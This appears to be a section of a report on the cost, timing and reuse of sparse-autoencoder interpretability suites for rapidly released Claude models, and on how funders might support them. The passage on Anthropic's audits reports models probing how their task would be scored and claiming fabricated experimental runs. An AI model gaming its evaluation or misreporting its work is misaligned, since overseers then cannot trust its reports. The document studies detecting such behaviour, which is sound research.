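A suite for auditing has to be ready while its model is current, which in 2026 often meant within weeks of the model's release. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 on May 28 and released at least seven more models by November 9. The dates below come from its system cards for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and Claude Opus 5.5, and from its announcements of Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Each Fable and Mythos pair is one model with different safeguards.

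| Line of models | Releases, May to November 2026 | Days between releases |
|---|---|---|
| Opus | 4.8 (May 28), 5 (July 24), 5.5 (September 22) | 57, 60 |
| Fable and Mythos | 5 (June 9), 5.1 (September 1), 5.2 (November 9) | 84, 69 |
| Sonnet | 5 (June 30), 5.5 (September 28) | 90 |

Across all three lines, a new model appeared at least every 24 days on average. Version numbers don't show whether a model was trained starting from its predecessor's weights, so outsiders can't use them to tell how much adaptation an old SAE would need.

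Gemma Scope 2 came out about nine months after Gemma 3. At that pace, a similar suite for Opus 4.8 would arrive well after Opus 5.5. A laboratory could be somewhat faster with its own model, because it can start before the model's release and doesn't have to prepare the tools for the public.

The formula includes compute but not this delay, so it may understate the value of reuse. Suppose a model stays current for 60 days and a new suite takes 45 days to build, leaving 15 days to use it for auditing the current model. If adapting an old suite takes half as long, the useful period rises to about 37 days, two and a half times as long, even though w is only 0.5.

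Outside evaluators have even less time. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tested Claude Opus 5.5 through the developer API over 10 business days before release. METR was measuring capabilities and did not need SAEs. An outside team that wanted to use them would need access to the model's activations, and would probably need to have most of its tools and data ready before it started.

### What laboratories build for each version

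Anthropic's system cards suggest that it keeps its methods from one model to the next but refits the tools. For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, Anthropic trained an SAE on only one layer of a post-training snapshot, about two thirds of the way through the model, which is far less than a suite. A laboratory that can answer its questions with one layer makes the unit itself smaller, which may save more than any reduction in w.

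The researchers also avoided labelling the whole dictionary. They started from a list of concepts, including deception, unsafe behaviour and reward hacking (getting a high score by unintended means). An automated pipeline wrote pairs of contrasting examples for each concept and found the latents that distinguished them. The team then flagged training transcripts on which one of these latents fired more strongly than the 99th percentile of a reference set. In one flagged transcript, a latent for "strategic manipulation" fired while the model searched the file system for information about how its task would be scored.

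A list of concepts and a program for writing examples can be reused on any model, so only the latents found with them need new labels. But a search for listed concepts can miss a dangerous one that nobody listed. Anthropic partly made up for this by adding latents that its researchers had noticed while reading individual transcripts.

The card describes vectors for emotions and personality traits, which the researchers obtained with methods from Anthropic's earlier research by contrasting the new model's activations on different stories or prompts. They also trained an early version of Mythos Preview to describe activations in words. The researchers reused the methods but made the vectors and this explainer from the new model.

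Even so, the tools didn't match the released model exactly, because Anthropic ran these analyses on various early versions of Mythos Preview. It warns that the behaviour they illustrate may not fully represent the final version. Starting before the final weights are ready gives a laboratory more time before release, but it has to assume that the remaining training changes the model little, just as it would when reusing tools on a fine-tuned model.

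By September the method had also changed. For Claude Mythos 5.1, as for Opus 5 in July, Anthropic gave a Claude-based investigator a natural-language autoencoder and had the investigator read transcripts that behavioural monitoring had flagged. All the activations again came from an early snapshot. In one example, the model wrote that a game strategy had won "in my runs", although it could not run code. The autoencoder described the passage as a made-up experiment.

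Anthropic had explained its interest in such descriptions in May. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that SAEs and attribution graphs taught the company's researchers a great deal, but notes that their outputs are complex and still need interpretation. If a laboratory had spent heavily on making its SAEs transferable between versions of Claude, it might have found them less central to its audits within months.

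Neither card describes an SAE carried over from an earlier model. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) at OpenAI refer to their group's comparison of fine-tuned models, described above. That comparison reused one SAE on closely related checkpoints, where adapting the SAE takes little or no work.

### Whether to fund suites or the means of making them

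Open suites make economic sense because many groups can share one fixed cost. Ten groups that each trained the same suite would spend ten units, whereas a shared suite costs one unit plus hosting, so sharing saves nine units minus hosting on a single model. By comparison, reuse at w = 0.5 saves one laboratory two units over four successors. This comparison somewhat overstates the savings from sharing, since most of the ten groups could never have afforded their own suite. Those groups benefit instead by doing research that would otherwise not have happened.

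Google DeepMind offered Gemma Scope 2 as a tool for the community. Goodfire released its SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B, with documentation and example notebooks, to speed up interpretability research on large models.

Open suites also influence which models people study. The work on grammatical number used Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 because SAEs were already available for them, and each further such paper makes those models more convenient for the next. A suite helps outsiders only if they can also run the model. An SAE for Claude would be of little use to a university group without Claude's activations, so a funder can't enable outside audits of closed models just by paying for suites.

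Adaptable methods are supported mainly by researchers who work on transfer and comparison. Chen and colleagues propose training expensive tools on a small model and moving them to a larger one. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) argues for comparing a new model with a familiar one instead of auditing it from scratch, partly because benchmarks test only for risks that people have already thought of.

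A comparison of this kind may not save any compute, because each pair of models needs a new crosscoder, but it gives researchers less to read. If a crosscoder has 131,072 latents and reserves 5 percent of them for the new model, researchers can start with those 6,600 or so. They may still miss a change in how the new model uses a shared latent.

Training details are the easiest thing to share, and leaving them out creates work for others. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) continues training Gemma Scope SAEs using the learning rate, batch size and several other settings from the original release. But the released weights have the training-time scaling folded in. The researchers had to undo it without knowing the constant, so they estimated one for each layer from their own data.

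A funder can support both by requiring anyone who receives a grant for an open suite to publish the code, scaling constants, text sources and evaluation sets along with the weights. This would add little to the cost of the suite, which is mostly training. The weights would serve research on the current model and later work on methods, and the rest would help whoever builds tools for the next model.
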